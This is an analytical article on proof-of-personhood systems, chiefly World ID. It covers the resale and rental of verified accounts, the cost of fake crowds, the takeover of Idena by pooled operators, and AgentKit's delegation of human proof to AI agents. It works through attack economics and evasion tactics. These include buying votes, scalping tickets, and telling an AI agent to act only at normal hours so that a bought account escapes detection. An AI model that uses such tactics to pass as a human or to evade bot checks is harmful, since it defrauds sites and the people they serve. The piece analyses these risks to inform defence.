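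The price makes this more likely, since it is hard to see how a broker could find a person, take them to an Orb, pay them and still make a profit on $0.50. The accounts might instead have been selfie-only, Orb-verified but with tokens the seller had already taken, cancelled, or fake. Escrow would protect a buyer who received nothing, but not one whose account stopped working after the platform had released the money.

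WLD was trading at about $0.25, so the $0.50 asking price equaled about two tokens. The 25 tokens that were worth about $50 in July 2023 would have brought in just over $6. The lower token price gave buyers less reason to pay for accounts, but also gave sellers less reason to go back to an Orb and reclaim them. For a buyer who wanted to get past a human check rather than collect tokens, $0.50 could still have been very cheap for a working account. The screenshot cannot show whether the accounts would have passed Face Auth.

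### World ID in 2026

Eleven days before those articles appeared, World had announced a major redesign, World ID 4.0. The company was trying to move beyond crypto, with new or expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder and other services, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

The new version no longer ties a World ID to one phone. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains that the account works on several devices and that users can replace its keys or recover access after losing them. Coinlive adds that users can revoke keys and appoint an agent to help with recovery.

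These features help an honest user whose phone is stolen, but they could help someone who buys an account too. If the buyer can replace the account's key, any copy the seller kept becomes useless. Access from several devices might also make it easier to share an account without handing over a phone. The seller's ability to take the account back depends on whether a new Orb scan still overrides all the keys and recovery arrangements the buyer has set up.

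The redesign came with a stronger face check for video calls. Zoom's integration uses a World system called Deep Face, which compares the signed picture from the Orb, a live face scan on the participant's device and the video everyone else sees. All three must match before a "Verified Human" badge appears. A host can require the check before letting people in, or ask for it during the call, such as before someone authorises a bank transfer. Lin could not pass it with Achieng's account unless Achieng was in front of the camera.

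## Does proof of personhood still work if people will lend their proof for money?

Proof of personhood still makes fake accounts more expensive, but it cannot guarantee that 1,000 verified accounts belong to 1,000 different people. If people sell or lend their World IDs, an attacker can get extra accounts by paying for them. Whether the price deters an attacker depends on how much the account can earn.

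In July 2023, Vitalik Buterin discussed attacks with the Worldcoin team and with Proof of Humanity, a project that verifies people by video. He reported in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* that neither was seeing many deepfakes. Attackers had little need for them because they could hire low-wage workers to sign up instead.

### The price of a thousand accounts

BlockBeats reported a price of $30 per World ID in 2023, so 1,000 false accounts would cost $30,000. ZachXBT's 2026 screenshot showed a price of $0.50, which would lower the total to $500, if the accounts worked at all. A spammer who earned $5 from each account before the site banned it would lose $25 per account at the higher price and make $4.50 at the lower one. An investment scammer who earned $200 per account would profit at either price.

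A buyer can also spread the cost over several sites. A $30 World ID used to open an account on each of ten sites costs $3 per site. If one site bans it, the other nine can't detect the ban.

Ordinary online accounts have much weaker protection. Adler and colleagues note that bots can pass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep them out, by sending them to people who solve each one for a fraction of a cent. Many sites also ask for a phone number, which adds to the cost, but virtual numbers are easy to get. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year as of 2022, but that range is too wide to show much about the price of an account.

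Proof of personhood works best against very large fake crowds. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission about its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. If each comment had required a separate World ID, the campaign would have cost about $540 million at $30 per ID, or $9 million at $0.50. The campaign would also have needed about as many World IDs as the project had issued by 2026. The price would probably have risen long before it had bought that many, because the people most willing to sell would have sold first. But a few hundred accounts can be enough to swing a small online poll, and a buyer could get those at the starting price.

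A market in World IDs also undermines rules that charge people more for each additional account. Buterin suggests that a site could let one person have *N* pseudonymous accounts for $*N*², so that two cost $4 and 100 cost $10,000. An attacker who wants 100 accounts and can buy World IDs for $30 each could instead buy 18 and open five or six accounts with each, spending $540 on IDs and $560 on accounts, or $1,100 in total. If IDs cost $0.50, the cheapest plan is to buy 100 and open one account with each, for $150.

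### Renting out a World ID

Someone who rents out a World ID keeps it. Achieng, the invented seller in Nairobi, could let Lin in Shenzhen use hers for one website or one afternoon. Re-verification doesn't prevent this, because she has no reason to cancel an ID that earns her money. A selfie check doesn't prevent it either, because she can take the selfie herself.

If a site checks only at sign-up, Achieng has to pass the check only once. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a person can use one credential to open any number of accounts on a service. People would pass the check repeatedly and hand each account to an AI. If each person is limited to one account per site, Achieng can do this only once on each site, and a farm needs a different person for every account on that site.

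Buterin sees little harm in renting out a day's share of free tokens. If Achieng can collect $0.36 worth of tokens today, Lin won't pay more than $0.36 for them, and Achieng has little reason to accept much less. The system still pays out only one share for her.

Votes are a bigger problem, because the buyer gains at other people's expense. Suppose 2,000 people vote on who receives a $100,000 grant. A single vote will almost never decide the result, so someone with no strong opinion might rent hers out for $5. An applicant could buy 1,001 votes, a majority, for about $5,000.

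Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, or MACI, is a voting system designed to make such deals unenforceable. A voter can cast a second vote that cancels the first, and nobody else can tell whether she has. Lin would be paying for a vote that Achieng might already have changed. But this fails if Lin has controlled the key since registration, because Achieng has no key to change the vote with.

Buterin proposes two remedies. One is to run the whole application inside a multi-party computation, in which several computers process data together without any of them seeing all of it. The system would give Achieng an account that nobody could link to her World ID. If she re-registered, it would deactivate the old account without revealing which one it was, so Lin might not learn that his votes had stopped counting. Achieng also couldn't prove to a buyer how she had voted.

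This would be difficult to build and run. Buterin considers a much smaller use of the technique, storing iris codes, and warns that even this would significantly complicate the software and the governance of the participants. Users would also have to trust the operators not to secretly combine their data.

His other remedy is to have four randomly chosen local participants jointly register each newcomer in person, so that a buyer can't substitute his own key. He does not estimate the work involved, but a million registrations would require helpers to show up four million times. And if a broker had already recruited most of the registered residents, the random selection could easily pick the broker's own people.

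A scheme could also let each person claim only a few benefits from a long list. Achieng would then have fewer unused benefits to rent out, if the list included enough things she wanted for herself.

None of these measures helps much if the owner doesn't care what the account does and will follow instructions as long as they are paid. This is roughly what happened on Idena, a puzzle-based blockchain that discouraged account sales by locking 20 per cent of each account's earnings.

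### How operators took over much of Idena

Idena's participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles by finding the order in which each set of pictures told a story. Everyone did this at the same time, so one person could rarely pass as two or three. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that bots did not manage to create fake accounts during the period they studied. However, many of the real people behind the accounts did not control them.

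Groups of Idena accounts kept sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment, which first suggested that one operator held all their keys. Modified versions of Idena's software then appeared that hid the secret key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people paid in local currency.

In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join pools openly. This made the pools visible and was supposed to remove operators' need to hold members' keys. It also made large pools cheaper to run, since an operator needed only one node (the software that runs the blockchain) for all the accounts. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent of the network, while independent accounts fell from 62 to 27 per cent.

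Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted simultaneously and for earnings that flowed to the operator and on to an exchange. With minor exceptions, every pool showed all the signs that an outsider held the keys. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools had 23 operators.

By May 2022, those 23 operators controlled at least 40 per cent of accounts and about 48 per cent of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 per cent of accounts and 24 per cent of rewards. The network had peaked at 15,778 participants in mid-April, and 40 per cent of that would have been roughly 6,000 accounts.

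The paper calls this puppeteering, meaning that the people solving the puzzles did not understand the system and could not hold the operator to account. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the keys. Some members may have been happy to let someone else handle the technical work, and the Russian operator said that people who had left were coming back. The paper argues that a legitimate key-keeping business would have advertised and attracted complaints, and it reports no advertisements or complaints. But workers recruited offline might never have visited Idena's forums. The operators who admitted paying people controlled about 14 per cent of the network.

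Whether the workers were content makes little difference to someone counting votes. Website owners who thought they were hearing from 6,000 independent people would have been hearing from 23 operators.

Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both held Idena tokens, while Ohlhaver held none and received no payment for the paper. A financial interest might have tempted the authors to play down the problem, but they also had a reason to emphasize it, because the original design's failure helped make the case for the replacement they were promoting. The transactions are public, so other researchers can check the findings about the keys.

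The Idena paper also argues that a trade in accounts can be an early stage of puppeteering, because operators turn to puppeteering when sales become unattractive. It includes Worldcoin in this warning. The idea is plausible, but Idena discouraged account sales throughout the study, so the paper does not document a shift from sales to puppeteering.

Idena's operators needed their workers every one to three weeks, whereas a World ID buyer in 2023 needed the seller only once. Getting a World ID requires a visit to an Orb, while people could solve Idena's puzzles anywhere with an internet connection. Idena's pools were also attractive partly because they spared people the chore of running a node, which World ID holders don't have to do.

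If more services require Face Auth, the two systems will become more alike, because a buyer will need the owner's face repeatedly. That would still make an attack more expensive. If each selfie cost $1 and a site required one every week, 1,000 accounts would cost $52,000 a year on top of the original price.

Idena partly solved vote buying by giving each pool of accounts a single vote. In May 2022, independent accounts made up only 27 per cent of the network but had about 89 per cent of the votes. World could not easily copy this rule because World ID's privacy protections prevent a website from seeing which accounts act together.

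### The case for an imperfect limit

Adler and colleagues accept that it is difficult to prevent people from transferring their credentials, so their definition of a good system requires credentials to expire or holders to re-authenticate regularly. They do not assess World ID against this requirement, but the May 2023 version appears to fail it, because its credentials did not expire and it had no working check on who was using them.

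The case for limiting each person to one credential does not depend on stopping every sale. The limit can make bans more expensive for spammers. A spammer who can open a new account with a new email address loses almost nothing when a site closes the old one. If the spammer has to buy a World ID each time, replacing ten banned accounts a day costs about $110,000 a year at $30 per ID, but less than $2,000 at $0.50. The limit also makes some frauds less effective, since a romance scammer with one dating profile will reach fewer victims than one with fifty.

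They also expect the limit to push up the price, because a person with only one credential has more to lose by selling it. This depends on the credential being useful to its owner. World has had trouble convincing everyday internet users to sign up, according to Axios, and someone who joined only for the tokens may have little other use for a World ID. If more services accept it, owners should become more reluctant to sell, but they could still rent it out for services they don't use. Achieng could let Lin use her World ID on a dating site Achieng will never join, and keep it for everything else.

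Adler and colleagues would prefer several organisations to issue credentials, so that no single issuer has too much power. But if a site accepted credentials from three issuers and allowed an account for each, 1,000 people willing to sell could supply 3,000 accounts.

The alternatives to proof of personhood also have problems. AI can solve CAPTCHAs and fake a selfie with a driving licence. Checking identity documents also reveals who someone is, when a site may only need to know that they are a person. Software that detects AI-generated text misses bots that only repost what real people have written.

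Perhaps the closest comparison is a subscription fee, which also puts a price on each account. But everyone has to pay a $30 fee, including people who can't afford it. With proof of personhood, an honest user only has to visit an Orb and have their eyes scanned, while an attacker who wants a thousand accounts has to pay for nearly all of them. Buterin worries that without any proof of personhood, people across the internet will end up relying on centralised identity systems, money or small closed communities.

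Several of the paper's authors, including two of its three lead authors, worked at OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs. The paper thanks an employee of Tools for Humanity for explaining how such systems work, discloses Altman's role in both companies and says it does not endorse World ID.

### AI agents with a human's proof

A valid proof shows that a human once registered at an Orb and that the account's current user has access to its key. That user could be an AI. Adler and colleagues point out that a dating site might ban AI from writing its members' messages but struggle to notice when someone hands over an account after signing up. The site could look for clues such as activity at all hours, but a careful operator could tell the AI to be active only during normal hours.

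AI also makes bought accounts more useful. In 2023, someone with 1,000 World IDs usually needed crude automation or many paid workers to make the accounts behave like different people. AI agents can now do much of that work, so getting enough verified accounts may become the main obstacle.

In March 2026, World launched a test version of AgentKit, a set of tools that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent. Snow (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that a company founded to protect humans from bots was now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity".

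Letting AI agents carry proof that a human is behind them makes sense because more people use agents to shop and make bookings, and a website that blocks all bots would turn these customers away. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, AgentKit works with x402, a payment system for AI agents developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare. A site can therefore ask an agent for a payment, proof that a unique human is behind it, or presumably both.

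World later extended AgentKit to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Unchained reported that a user connects their World ID through a web interface, creates an API key (a password for software) and links the agent to it.

The proof shows only that someone with control of a registered World ID authorised the agent. That person may not be the one whose eyes the Orb scanned, and there may be no one watching what the agent does. The proof can still support a limit per person. For example, a ticket seller could allow two tickets per human, however many agents each customer sends.

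Suppose Lin buys 50 World IDs and gives each one to an agent. The ticket seller would see agents for 50 different people and sell them 100 tickets. At $30 per ID, the IDs add $15 to the cost of each ticket, which might make reselling them unprofitable. At $0.50, they add 25 cents. Lin could also use the same IDs for the next concert, which would lower the cost per ticket further.

Delegation could make renting easier too. Achieng might create an API key and send it to Lin without giving up her phone or her World ID. World could make this harder by requiring a fresh selfie before important purchases, but frequent checks would make the agent much less useful.

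Adler and colleagues hope that delegation will make people answer for their agents, because a site could suspend the person behind an agent that misbehaves. If Achieng has sold her World ID to Lin and Lin's agent misbehaves, Lin would have to buy another ID. The suspension could also shut Achieng out of a site she has never visited, at least until she resets her ID.

By July 2024 the project had announced 6 million sign-ups, and by 2026 it counted about 18 million verified people. Its partners in April 2026 included Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, the online shop software provider Shopify, the business login provider Okta and the investment firm VanEck.

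Account sales would threaten some of these services more than others. A $30 World ID isn't worth buying to get a shop's $5 discount for each human, unless the buyer can use the same ID at many shops. A dating service is at greater risk, because a scammer needs only one convincing profile to take thousands of dollars from a victim. Deep Face gives video calls better protection, since Lin would have to hire Achieng for every meeting.
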